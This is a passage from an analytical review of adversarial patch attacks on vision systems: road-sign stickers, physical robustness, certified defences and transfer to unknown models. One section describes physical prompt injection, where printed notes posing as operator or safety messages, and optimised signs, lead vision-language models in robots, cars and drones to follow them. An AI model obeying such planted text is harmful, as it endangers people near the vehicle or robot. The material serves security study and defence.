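A patch beats simpler sabotage mainly when people must notice nothing wrong. An attacker who wants a trap to stay in place for weeks cannot simply remove a sign, because people would notice. Recent attacks on road signs are designed to be inconspicuous. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) confines the pattern to the edges of the sign, because drivers look at the middle. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents DiffSign, a method for making patches that the sign-recognition model classifies as a particular road sign but that are meant to look like advertising logos or graffiti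 to drivers.

Both designs respond to a weakness of earlier patches, whose unnatural patterns might alert drivers or cause legal trouble. An ordinary patch can therefore leave a sign readable and still fail this condition. Disguising a patch can also require making it much larger, as with the peace-sign version of the toaster patch. The DiffSign paper reports that earlier natural-looking patches had limited effect in the physical world. However, people can see a sticker without understanding its purpose. Many road signs carry graffiti, and few drivers would suspect that a particular mark was meant to fool a vision system.

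An attacker might also use a patch to make the system detect an object that isn't there, such as a pedestrian or a stop sign. Covering or removing something can't do this. But a fake sign can, and it needs no computation because the model has already learned to recognise signs. Shops sell T-shirts with speed-limit signs on them. Evtimov and colleagues describe an experiment in which projected images of stop signs, pedestrians and lane markings made an autonomous vehicle stop or leave its lane. Projection needs careful setup or expensive equipment, but the images were ordinary pictures. A patch is better than a fake sign only if people nearby must not recognise the false object, so this reason also depends on the need for secrecy.

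Wanting a particular wrong output is a weaker reason to use a patch than it looks. Pintor and colleagues' tests showed that patches are worst at producing a chosen output when the attacker doesn't know the model. An attacker who wants a car to mistake one sign for another could paste a picture of the second sign over the first.

Gilmer and colleagues make the same point about face recognition and cheque reading. Researchers have built patterned glasses that make a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for someone else. At a guarded checkpoint, however, an attacker would do better with a prosthetic disguise good enough to fool the guard too. If a machine misread an altered cheque, a bank clerk who compared the scan with the transaction would notice, so a traditional forgery may be the better choice.

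An attacker may also want to stay within the law, or at least have an excuse. Putting a patch on someone else's road sign is defacement, just as covering it with a bag or paint is. A patch has a larger advantage on surfaces the attacker owns, such as a coat, a car or a roof, but even there simple methods often provide a better excuse. A driver who wants to avoid traffic-camera fines could use a computed pattern on the number plate, but a reading error may only send the photograph to a human reviewer. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that such a driver would prefer fake mud or a spray that overexposes the plate in photographs, because these also stop the reviewer from reading the plate. Mud is also easier to explain than an adversarial pattern, because it can get onto a plate by accident.

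The last condition is that the pattern has to move with its wearer. The objection that an attacker could simply cover or remove a stop sign is weakest here, because people can't be covered or removed in the same way. A mask may defeat face recognition, but it attracts attention, and a person detector can still find the wearer. Researchers have therefore put patterns on clothing, umbrellas and car wraps. Wearers also have an obvious reason to want privacy and may not be breaking any law.

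Secrecy and mobility are therefore the best reasons to choose a patch, but it is hard to have both. People will look at a pattern that is large and bold enough to work as its wearer moves about.

### Signs that a model can read

Another simple method has appeared since about 2025. Some robots, drones and experimental driving systems now use vision-language models, which are multimodal models that can read text in images and answer in text. An attacker may be able to give such a system an instruction by writing it on a piece of paper and leaving it where the camera will see it. Researchers call this physical prompt injection.

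Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) tested plain printed notes in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. They photographed a table of fruit, vegetables and coloured baskets from above, with a note below the baskets in each photograph, and asked a model to plan a robot arm's next move. Some of the 20 notes gave a basket a false label. Others changed the sorting rule, were worded as if they came from an operator or safety system, or directly contradicted the command. The control was a note wishing the reader a nice day.

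Across 5,670 trials, the notes produced the intended result 27.0% of the time with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. All three models are well behind the strongest of late 2026. Detailed commands did not protect the models. With Gemini, the attack success rate was 21.3% when the operator named only the right basket and 41.2% when the operator spelled out the whole sorting rule. No robot moved in these tests, so these rates describe only the models' outputs.

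In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's written explanation mentioned the note, which the model had read correctly and followed. In this respect the notes are more like the cones than like patches, because the system interprets the scene correctly but responds badly.

Other work suggests that the effect persists outside the laboratory. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers navigation tasks in an office, a building and an outdoor road-level setting. Larger text generally worked better, and rotated text worked less well even when people could still read it easily. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), on wearable cameras, raises the possibility that ordinary text in the surroundings could have the same effect by accident, which would make it easier for an attacker to deny intent.

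Plain signs are unreliable, though. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) held up signs telling a driving model to go ahead while pedestrians were crossing, and the model correctly decided to stop. The same word on a sign with slightly different colours made it proceed. They then built a program that searches over a sign's wording and appearance. Its best success rates in simulation were 95.5% for a system that finds objects in drone footage, 81.8% for a driving model and 72.8% for a drone choosing where to land. On a real robotic vehicle, the best rate was at least 87%.

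Achieving those rates took skill. Burbano and colleagues' attacker doesn't need the model's parameters, but can query the model beforehand and knows the instructions that its developers gave it. An attacker using written signs can therefore have modest success with almost no effort, or high success with real preparation. Patches have no low-effort version, because a pattern must be computed to have a particular effect.

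Against vision systems that can follow written instructions, readable text is a serious alternative to a patch. Burbano and colleagues argue that patches are poorly suited to attacking such systems, partly because of limits on a patch's size and the camera's viewing angle. A patch is the better choice against an ordinary object detector, which only finds and labels objects and can't follow instructions. Text may also be easier to defend against. Samarakoon and colleagues blocked every written note by masking all text in the picture before it reached the model, though this also prevents a robot from reading labels it needs. Warning the model to ignore written instructions stopped between 75% and 100% of attacks, depending on the model.

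### How large a patch the defences assume

An attacker who needs to stay unnoticed has reason to use a small patch, but the strongest defences are built to stop small patches. Most defences have only been shown to stop particular known attacks. A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that, for certain images, no patch within stated limits can change the system's answer, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. The limits usually allow one square patch, up to a set size, anywhere in the image.

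*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) presents a certified defence that works with any image classifier. The defence covers the image with each of 36 overlapping square masks, one at a time, and classifies each result. If all 36 labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it tests each masked image that produced a minority label by adding every possible second mask, one at a time. It returns a minority label only if the label stays the same under every second mask. If none does, it returns the majority label.

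The proof requires the classifier to label the unpatched image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If a patch is then added, at least one mask covers it completely, and the label under that mask stays correct whatever the second mask hides. A wrong label can only come from a mask that leaves some of the patch exposed. Adding a second mask that covers the patch restores the correct label, so the wrong label fails the test.

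All of this requires masks big enough to cover the patch. For an image $n$ pixels wide, a patch up to $w$ pixels wide and $k$ mask positions along each side, the step between masks $s$ and the mask width $m$ are

$$s = \left\lceil \frac{n - w + 1}{k} \right\rceil, \qquad m = w + s - 1$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. With $n = 224$ and $k = 6$, a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the image and needs masks 64 pixels wide. A patch 112 pixels wide covers a quarter of the image and needs masks 130 pixels wide. Two of those in opposite corners hide almost two-thirds of the picture, and the classifier still has to name the object. The guarantee therefore covers fewer images as the assumed patch grows.

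| Assumed square patch, share of image | ImageNet images with a guaranteed correct label |
|---|---|
| 1% | 66.4% |
| 2% | 62.1% |
| 3% | 59.0% |
| 8% (64 pixels wide) | 46.1% |
| 25% (112 pixels wide) | 20.5% |

Splitting the patch also helps the attacker. In a test on 500 images, Xiang and colleagues could guarantee correct predictions on 63.2% of them against one square covering 2% of the image, but on only 45.8% against two squares covering 1% each.

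The PatchCleanser check needs an unpatched image with a known label, and a camera in use may already have a patch in view. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, try to certify images as they arrive, patched or not. They attacked 500 ImageNet images digitally, using squares that covered about 0.5% or 2% of the picture. The larger square fooled the undefended model every time. Of the images that fooled it, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% at the smaller size and 24.8% at the larger. The leading defence of the PatchCleanser type certified none of them. Neither of the two rival defences in the comparison could certify any image against two squares 48 pixels wide, each covering less than 5% of the picture.

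A square covering 2% of an image is about one-seventh as wide as the image. If a road sign 75 cm wide fills the picture, the square corresponds to a sticker about 11 cm across. Patterns in physical tests are often much larger. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test in which two printed bars covered about 19% of a speed-limit sign. Undefended models read the sign correctly in 6 of 16 photographs. Models with the paper's own defence, which does not guarantee a correct reading, did so in 12 of 16. If the sign filled a classifier's input, the bars would cover about nine times the area of a 2% square, in two separate pieces. Other researchers have used posters the size of a whole sign, or patterned umbrellas. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) extends the pattern over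 the entire surface of a vehicle, partly so that it works from more viewpoints than a local patch.

A guarantee for the small square doesn't cover these larger patterns. If no mask covers the whole patch, every masked image may still contain part of it. The attacker may then be able to make all 36 labels agree on the wrong answer, which the program would return without further checks. A larger patch may still fail, but the proof no longer rules out its success. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that underestimating the patch's size undermines the defence. They use a single small square mainly because defending against it is an open research problem and they can compare their results with earlier work. The small-norm limit became standard for a similar reason, though a small square at least resembles something a person could stick to a sign.

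Such a guarantee still has some value against a physical attacker. Where it holds, the attacker has to use a larger pattern or several, and so loses some of the secrecy that made a patch worth choosing. But the guarantee is slow to compute. The most accurate version of PatchCleanser took about 0.67 seconds per image, far too slow for every frame of a video. A faster version took 0.08 seconds but guaranteed only 44.3% of images against the 2% square.

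Measuring a patch as a share of the image can also mislead, because masking defences depend on how much of the object remains visible. A distant sign may fill less than 1% of a car's camera frame, so a poster over the whole sign would count as a very small patch. But a mask large enough to cover the poster would also hide the sign, leaving the classifier nothing to recognise. For the same reason, these defences cannot help when someone has put a bag over the sign.

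## How printed patches fare at real distances, angles and light

### The stop-sign dispute of 2017 and 2018

Five months before the toaster sticker appeared, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks posed little danger to self-driving cars because a car keeps moving. They altered photographs of stop signs so that the YOLO detector missed them, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from two distances. At 0.5 m, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered prints but only 29% of those altered by the most effective method. At 1.5 m, it detected 28% of the unaltered prints and 27% of the altered ones, so the alterations made almost no difference. The group concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only within a narrow range of distances and would read it correctly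 in most frames recorded on the approach.

The experiment was weaker than the paper's title suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered prints at 1.5 m, so an attack had few detections left to prevent. The group had also computed each pattern for a single view. They then tested YOLO on patterns computed against a traffic-sign classifier. With one of these, YOLO detected 70% as many altered prints as unaltered ones at 0.5 m, but only 23% as many at 1.5 m. So distance doesn't always weaken a pattern, and a coarse pattern may work best from farther away than a fine one.

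Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make a single pattern that worked from many distances and angles. Two groups answered that same month. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye et al., 2017) introduced expectation over transformation, the averaging method behind the 3D-printed turtle and the universal patch. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017) reported that black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier give it the attackers' chosen label in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving vehicle.

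In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt's videos and found that both detected the altered signs about as well as ordinary ones (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). They traced the difference from Eykholt's results to cropping. Eykholt's group had cut the sign out of each frame and resized it to 32 by 32 pixels, so distant and nearby signs reached the classifier at the same size. A detector has to find the sign itself and rarely frames it exactly, so a pattern would also have to work off-centre in the box.

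Lu and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone could make such a pattern, but two months later they made some in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (2017). Eykholt's group reported in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018) that their original stickers were indeed too weak to fool detectors. Their new posters and stickers made a detector ignore a stop sign from various distances and angles. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes bold patterns that fooled an off-the-shelf Faster R-CNN, although a person would probably still recognise the stop sign.

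These results disproved the idea that movement defeats every pattern. They didn't show how much of a car's approach a patch could survive.

### From the file to the model's input

Even a bold pattern degrades at each step between the attacker's computer and the model. Printing changes its colours. Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, printed patches on an industrial machine costing about $35,000 and photographed them with three cameras. Over 99% of the pixels differed from the digital original, but 78% of pixels also changed between photographs of an untouched scene taken 30 seconds apart, so the size of the differences is more informative. The largest difference averaged 221 levels, on a scale of 256, for the printed patches and 75 for the untouched scene.

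Unlike a road sign, a shirt bends, which shifts parts of a printed pattern relative to one another and hides some of it in folds. Some designers of clothing patches therefore simulate creases and stretching while they compute the pattern (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025, *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*).

Angle and distance both shrink the patch in the picture. Its width in pixels is roughly

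$$w = \frac{f\,W\cos\theta}{d}$$

where $W$ is the real width of the patch, $d$ its distance from the camera, $\theta$ the angle by which it turns away to the side, and $f$ the camera's focal length expressed in pixels. Take a camera that records images 1,920 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, which makes $f$ about 1,660. A patch 25 cm wide that faces the camera is 42 pixels wide at 10 m and 8 pixels wide at 50 m. If the product then shrinks the image to a width of 640 pixels, those figures fall to 14 and less than 3. Turning the patch by 60° halves them again.

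As the patch shrinks in the image, each pixel covers a larger piece of it and records that piece's average colour. Fine stripes and speckles blur into a single colour, and only large blocks of colour remain. Bagley and colleagues point out that the same averaging happens when software resizes the image.

Light changes the patch's contrast and brightness. A simple model of this effect is $P' = \alpha P + \beta$, where $P$ is a pixel's original value on a scale from 0 to 1, $P'$ is its new value, $\alpha$ sets the contrast and $\beta$ the brightness. With $\alpha = 0.4$, two areas of the patch that differed by 0.5 differ by 0.2. If the light is too strong for the camera's exposure setting, all areas with values above 1 become white, and the differences between them disappear.

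Motion blurs the pattern while the shutter is open. At 50 km/h a car travels about 14 cm during an exposure of a hundredth of a second. With the camera above, this blurs a sign 3 m to the side of the car's path by about 7 pixels at 10 m and by less than 1 pixel at 30 m. Blur from forward motion is therefore worst at close range, where the patch also looks largest. A shaking camera or a long exposure at night could blur the pattern more, but researchers have measured these effects much less often than distance and angle.

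The camera's own processing removes more detail, but automatic exposure can help the attacker by preventing the patch from turning white.

### Road signs, a tabletop and a Jeep

The largest test of patches on road signs is the *REAP* benchmark, which Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues built from street photographs taken around the world. For each of 14,651 real signs, they worked out the viewing angle and the lighting so that software could draw a patch on the sign to match. They chose the drawing method by comparing its output with photographs of real signs carrying printed patches. The attacker in their tests knows the detector and computes one patch for each type of sign.

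The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or mislabelled. The detectors in the last three columns were trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training.

| Patch on the sign | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, trained | YOLOF, trained | DINO, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| 25 × 25 cm | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
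| 25 × 51 cm | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| Two of 25 × 51 cm | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 57.7 | 3.6 |

The smallest patch made an untrained detector fail on 11 to 18 more signs per hundred. Only the two large bars caused failures on at least half the signs. Eykholt's group covered about as much of their stop signs in 2018 as these bars did, which helps explain their better results.

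The researchers also measured how much simpler tests overstate patches' success. On a version of the benchmark with fewer sign types, the smallest patch succeeded on 28% to 39% of real signs, depending on the detector, compared with 57% to 89% of clean drawings of signs pasted into photographs. Lighting accounted for much of the gap. Leaving out the lighting step raised the success rate by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN, while simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect.

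The researchers suggest that adversarial training may be enough to protect against patches in the real world. Their figures support this for small patches, but the adversarially trained YOLOF still failed on 58% of signs with the two large bars. The trained DINO did better with patches than without, so the researchers suspected that it had partly memorised what the training patches looked like.

In a smaller, more closely controlled study, *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) set out a bottle, a cup, a plant, a tennis racket and a few other objects indoors and attacked two detectors with patches printed on ordinary paper. One patch, computed against YOLOv3, was meant to suppress every detection in the scene. It still worked when tilted by up to 40° but failed when rotated by more than 20° in its own plane. It also stopped working on the racket when the two were about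 400 pixels apart.

Dim light made little difference to this patch, but overexposure and blue-to-magenta light each made it useless. The researchers used a small neural network to reproduce the coloured light in software as closely as they could. The detector's average precision was 0.14 in the digital copy and 0.40 in the real room, so the patch looked much more damaging in software than it was.

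Patches placed directly over an object did better. A 7 cm square computed against YOLOv5 completely hid the cup and the bottle from the detector when it faced the camera. The racket needed an 11 cm square, which cut the detector's confidence from 0.92 to 0.13. Tilting that square by 30° in one direction raised the confidence to 0.77.

Aerial tests produced the most discouraging result for attackers. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested patches for the RAND Corporation and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers fixed printed squares 1.2 m wide to the roof of a Jeep, laid others along its route through the Californian desert, and filmed it from a drone, mostly from about 120 m up. The patches were meant to create false detections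 and draw the detector away from real objects. In 22 video sequences, the researchers found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. They concluded that the real-world threat from adversarial examples may be overstated.

The researchers checked for mistakes. The same patches worked when pasted digitally into the desert images, and the printed ones caused false detections in close-up phone photographs. The printed patches probably failed because of their size. In a digital test, shrinking the patch or the background image to 89.5% of its original size was enough to cancel the attack. Some of the printed patches had shrunk far more. The researchers had computed them on satellite images in which each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponded to a square 48 m across, while the printed version was about 40 times narrower.

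Hartnett and colleagues averaged over changes of size for only one of their eight patches, varying it between half and double the original. They saw no improvement, but that range was far too narrow for the mismatch in scale. The detectors were also poor. The one trained on satellite images scored 0.05 on a test where the baseline model scored about 0.22, and it labelled the Jeep a haul truck. The study is good evidence that a standard patch-making program, used without careful attention to scale, produces patches that fail from the air, but it is much weaker evidence about an attacker who designs for the right altitude.

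### One good view and a whole approach

A car travelling at 50 km/h takes 3.6 seconds to go from 60 m to 10 m away from a sign. In that time, a camera recording 30 frames a second captures about 108 frames, and the sign becomes six times as wide in the image. A photograph of a successful patch shows the result for one of those frames, usually a favourable one.

In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) try to map a fixed patch's "operational envelope", meaning all the views from which it works. They first printed patches and stuck them on seven objects, including three road signs, a laptop and a book. They photographed each object from about 300 positions and counted how often a classifier, which the attacker knew, gave the attacker's chosen label. It did so for 45% of the photographs overall, but the rate varied widely.

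| Distance | Up to 15° | 15° to 45° | Over 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | 62.6% | 30.2% | 0.2% |
| 1 to 3 m | 60.7% | 49.0% | 66.9% |
| Over 3 m | 24.7% | 20.2% | – |

The 66.9% is surprising given the 0.2% above it. The seven objects may not be equally represented in every cell, so the table doesn't show a clear limit for angle. The drop beyond 3 m is more consistent.

Yuan and Zhang compared these photographs with the usual digital shortcut, in which software warps a flat patch and pastes it onto a picture of the object. For close views at more than 45°, the shortcut predicted a success rate of 60%, but the real rate was almost zero, as the table shows. A pasted patch keeps much of the pattern's front-facing appearance, while a real patch seen from the side is partly hidden.

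They then built 3D models of real scenes from photographs, attached patches to objects in them and generated thousands of new views. In 28 street scenes from Waymo's driving data, they tried to hide traffic signs from two recent detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The patches made the detectors miss more signs from favourable positions, but the effect weakened quickly as distance and angle changed. It also weakened unevenly, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. The two detectors failed in different places, so a patch tuned to work throughout one car's approach may fail during parts of another's.

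These driving results need some caution because the computer models overestimated success beyond 3 m, predicting 42% for head-on views where real photographs showed 25%. Cars usually need to read signs from much farther away than 3 m. The check against real photographs also used a classifier, so Lu's old complaint still applies to this part of the evidence.

How much of the approach an attack must disrupt depends on how the car uses its camera frames. If frames failed independently at the 84.8% rate from Eykholt's moving-vehicle test, ten in a row would all fail only 19% of the time. In practice, neighbouring frames look alike and tend to fail together, so an attack may cause a long run of errors at one stage of the approach and none at another.

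### Making the patch in front of the camera

Biton and colleagues avoid printing by computing the patch in the scene itself. They point a projector and a camera at the target, project a pattern, photograph the result, use the photograph to adjust the pattern, and repeat. Each photograph captures the effects of colour errors, lighting and camera noise, so the program adjusts the pattern to account for them.

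Indoors, with a single lens, patches computed by projector worked far better than printed ones. A printed patch left YOLOv3's confidence at 1.00 for a small stop sign and 0.96 for a model car, while the patches computed by projector reduced it to 0 and 0.16. Outdoors, the researchers made a detector miss a parked car and reduced its confidence in a stop sign from 0.95 to 0.39.

The effect of the projected patches seems to depend heavily on viewpoint, however. When the researchers used both lenses of a stereo camera and kept the higher of the two scores, the detector's confidence in the model car rose from 0.16 to 0.59. Across 81 runs, the median loss of confidence was 45% from straight ahead but no more than 11% at 20° to either side, although the results varied too much for this difference to be statistically significant. The attack worked best at 1.5 m, but beyond that distance the detector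 missed the car even without a patch, and an object at the limit of detection is easy to hide, as in Lu's first experiment.

Biton and colleagues conclude that attackers must compute patches in the physical scene to be sure of success. This seems too strong, because Yuan and Zhang's printed patches worked in over 60% of close, head-on photographs. Biton and colleagues' printed patches were small, covering about 6% of the model car and 11% of the stop sign, and were often weak even in digital form. Projecting a patch also requires a still target, a clear line of sight and a suitable surface. The projected patch cut confidence by 45% on a blue cup, compared with 100% on a white one.

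Bagley and colleagues focused on distance instead. Their program groups neighbouring pixels into blocks of a single colour while it computes the patch, so the pattern has less fine detail to lose. They displayed the patches on a screen in front of life-sized cardboard cut-outs of celebrities and filmed them from 2 m to 9 m away and from up to 45° to either side. At most distances and angles, the clustered patches hid the figures from YOLOv2, an old detector, better than an earlier patch design did.

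All the patches still tended to weaken with distance, and their performance varied in ways the researchers couldn't fully explain. With real people, the patches failed in most of the positions and rotations tried. The screen also made the task easier, because it gives off its own light and needs no printer. Bagley and colleagues did not report physical results against detectors that the patches were not computed for, because those results were too poor.

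### Which conditions still defeat a patch

Attackers who know the model have largely overcome moderate changes of viewpoint. When Yuan and Zhang computed patches without averaging over transformations, the patches almost never worked away from the original view. Averaging over large changes of angle, position and size considerably widened the range of views from which they worked, but even larger changes did not consistently widen it further. Averaging only over blur, noise and compression barely helped. Printer colours also look like a smaller obstacle than they once did, since restricting a patch to printable colours did not noticeably change this range.

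A patch's small size in the image remains the hardest limit. No computation can recover detail that the camera didn't record, so a patch meant to work from farther away must be larger or have a coarser pattern. Very steep angles have a similar effect, but they give a car only limited protection because it sees roadside signs at shallow angles until it is close. On a straight road, a sign 3 m to the side of the car's path is only 17° off-centre at 10 m and reaches 40° at less than 4 m, which is probably too late to protect the car. Drones and high-mounted cameras view many surfaces at much steeper angles.

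Strong or coloured light still defeats some patches. The obvious remedy, adding random colour changes and noise while computing the patch, made no significant difference in the *REAP* tests. But a patch on a sign stays there through many kinds of light, so an attacker who would accept any car can wait until the light is right. An attacker who needs the patch to work on one particular car at one particular moment is unlikely to succeed.

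## What the attacker must know about the target model

When a printed patch worked from many positions, the researchers usually had a copy of the target model. Someone who wants to fool a product rarely starts with one. How much this matters depends on which parts of the researchers' knowledge an attacker can succeed without.

### Five kinds of access

White-box experiments assume several kinds of access, and an outsider may have only some of them. The most valuable is access to the model's parameters, the weights set during training, because they let an attacker calculate gradients exactly. An attacker who knows the architecture, which is the arrangement of the network's layers, can build a surrogate model of the same design, and one who also knows the training data can train that surrogate on similar pictures.

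Preprocessing is everything that happens to a picture between the sensor and the model, such as cropping, resizing and colour correction. An attacker who knows these steps can leave out details of a pattern that preprocessing would remove. The attacker may also be able to run a query attack, which means trying patterns on the target and observing the results.

The table shows what an attacker can do with each kind of access and how an outsider might get it. Most entries are inferences from how companies sell and run these products.

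| Access | What it permits | Car | Consumer device | Cloud service | Street camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | White-box attack | Examining a car the attacker owns, or a public model if the maker used one | Examining the device or its published software, if the model runs on the device | Rarely available, unless the service runs a public model | Copying a stolen camera's storage, if the model runs on the camera |
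| Architecture | Transfer attack from a surrogate of the same design | Company talks, patents, open-source driving software | Software files | Technical papers and documentation | Copied software, patents |
| Training data | Surrogate that has learned similar features | Public driving datasets, the attacker's own footage | Public photo collections | Public photo collections | Leaked training material, footage from similar cameras |
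| Preprocessing | Pattern suited to what the model receives | Camera specifications | Pictures the device saves | Documentation, test uploads | Pictures copied from a camera |
| Repeated trials | Query attack, or picking the best of several patches | Slow, in an owned or rented car | Private and almost unlimited | Fast, but the provider may charge for them and monitor them | Easy to pass the camera, hard to see its answer |

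### Why patches transfer

Two networks trained separately to recognise the same things tend to learn some of the same features, such as particular edges, textures and shapes. A pattern that strongly pushes one network towards classifying an image as a toaster will therefore often push another the same way to some extent.

Gradients give a more exact account. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the attacker's score on the surrogate, taken with respect to the patch's pixels, and $g_t$ the same gradient on the target. If the attacker changes the patch by a small step of length $\eta$ in the direction that raises the surrogate's score fastest, the target's score changes by about

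$$\eta \,\lVert g_t \rVert \cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who knew the target's own gradient would gain $\eta \lVert g_t \rVert$, so $\cos\varphi$ is the share of that gain that survives the transfer. A patch 50 pixels wide has 7,500 colour values. If the two models had nothing in common, the cosine would typically be only about 0.01 in size, and as likely negative as positive. A cosine of 0.2 is therefore far above chance, and it gives the attacker a fifth of the white-box gain at each step. The formula holds only for small steps, however, and the two models may drift apart over the hundreds of steps that a patch takes.

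Computing a patch on several surrogate models at once helps because averaging their gradients partly cancels what is specific to each model and keeps what they share.

### Why transfer fails

An attacker choosing a surrogate has to guess how the target model was built. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) describe this problem in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*. When they tried to test models that large technology companies offer through online interfaces, they didn't know the training data, the number of examples in each class or the architecture.

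They then measured how much each wrong guess about the target model reduces an attack's success. They collected photographs for three simple tasks (bicycles or motorbikes, cats or dogs, men or women), once from Bing and once from Google. They trained 72 classifiers on these photographs, using three architectures and four different balances between the two classes, and used each model to compute attacks on every other model trained for the same task. The architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) were already old, and the attacks changed the whole image, not just a patch. The experiment is still useful because it varies one unknown at a time, which nobody can do with a closed product.

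Matching the target's architecture mattered most. The attacks did much better when the surrogate and the target had the same architecture, even if one was trained on images from Bing and the other on images from Google. When the architectures differed, most attacks almost always failed. An attacker who guesses the architecture may therefore not need the target's training data, though two sets of web photographs are probably more alike than a public dataset and a car maker's private footage.

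When only a fifth of the target's training pictures belonged to one class, attackers could easily make the target mistake that class for the common one, but they hardly ever managed the reverse. If patches behave the same way, it may be easier to hide a kind of object that is rare in the training data than to make the system detect one that isn't there. The attacks also transferred poorly to models that made almost no errors on ordinary pictures, and well to models that often misclassified them.

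Alecci and colleagues also tested six alterations that require no model, such as blurring the picture or turning it grey. These beat the computed attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the surrogate and target had different architectures. The most effective of the six was a black square placed at random over the middle of the picture. It was also the most conspicuous, but its success suggests that covering part of an object can work better than a pattern computed on a surrogate unlike the target.

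A patch can fail even when the attacker has guessed the network correctly if the product preprocesses images differently than the attacker assumed, because shrinking the image may remove detail that the pattern relies on.

The attacker also doesn't know the detector's confidence threshold, which the developer chooses. The detector reports an object only when its confidence exceeds this threshold. In Biton and colleagues' outdoor test, confidence in the stop sign fell to 0.39, so a product with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the sign, while one with a threshold of 0.3 would still report it. A transferred patch usually lowers confidence by less than a white-box one, so its success is more likely to depend on the threshold.

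### Transfer to commercial image services

Keeping a model secret is weak protection on its own. Nie and colleagues fooled closed multimodal models most of the time, as did Jia and colleagues. This may be partly because developers train such models on overlapping collections of web pictures and captions, which would give the models many features in common.

However, both groups could alter every pixel of an image file. A patch leaves most of the picture unchanged, and a printed one also has to work when seen through a camera, so the same models might resist patches much better. Results for models tested alone also may not carry over to production cars or commercial drones, which combine a model with other sensors and software.

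There doesn't seem to be a reliable rule for choosing a surrogate either. Alecci and colleagues cite work by Mao and colleagues on commercial image-recognition services, which found that no architecture was consistently the best surrogate and that simple models were not reliably better than complex ones. They also cite research on social media users who got pornographic pictures past automatic filters by applying ordinary image effects. Those users had no surrogate, but they could post a picture and see whether the site removed it.

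### Learning from the target's answers

A cloud service might answer 1,000 queries, the upper end of NIST's estimate, within minutes. Changing a pattern on a sign and driving past it 1,000 times would take about 83 hours, at five minutes per trial. The attacker would also learn less from each trial. A cloud service may return a confidence score, which shows whether a small change to the pattern helped, but a car that either brakes or doesn't will respond the same way to most small changes.

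A more practical plan is to compute several patches on surrogates and use the target only to choose among them. If each patch had an independent one-in-ten chance of working, ten patches would give the attacker a 65% chance that at least one worked. Patches computed on the same surrogates tend to fail together, so the real chance would be lower. But anyone who can buy or rent the product can run ten trials.

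The highest success rates for black-box patches come from purely digital tests. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a program to turn an ordinary-looking image into a patch that makes a classifier give a chosen label. With patches 64 pixels wide, or about 8% of the picture, the attack succeeded at least 99.5% of the time on each of six ImageNet classifiers. Several of these were transformers, a newer kind of network than those in the toaster experiment. On three traffic-sign classifiers, the attack produced the chosen label for 95% to 99% of pictures. A full run took at most a day on one high-end consumer graphics card.

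In every test, Kazoom and colleagues used software to paste the patch into the image file, and they left printed patches, changing light and different viewing angles to future work. For each picture, the software placed the patch where a ResNet-50 surrogate responded most strongly to the attacker's class. On one traffic-sign model, the attack's success rate fell from 98.5% at the chosen spot to 3.7% at a random one. A person can choose where to put a sticker on a sign but can't move it for every frame.

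It is unclear whether the attack is black-box. Kazoom and colleagues call it that because they say it needs no gradients from the target. But their program improves the patch by following the gradient of an error measure that includes the probability the target gives to the attacker's label. Calculating such a gradient usually requires the target's parameters. An outsider could instead estimate it by querying the target. The crudest method, changing each of the patch's 12,288 colour values in turn, would take over 12,000 queries for one adjustment, though better methods need far fewer. Kazoom and colleagues don't explain how they got the gradient or report how many queries they used.

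Some of the numbers also conflict. For what appears to be the same model and patch size, the success rate for a patch in the centre of the picture is 79.9% in one table and 99.9% in another. The study gives stronger evidence that modern classifiers are vulnerable to well-placed patches than that an attacker could find those patches without access to the model.

### Is white-box access unrealistic?

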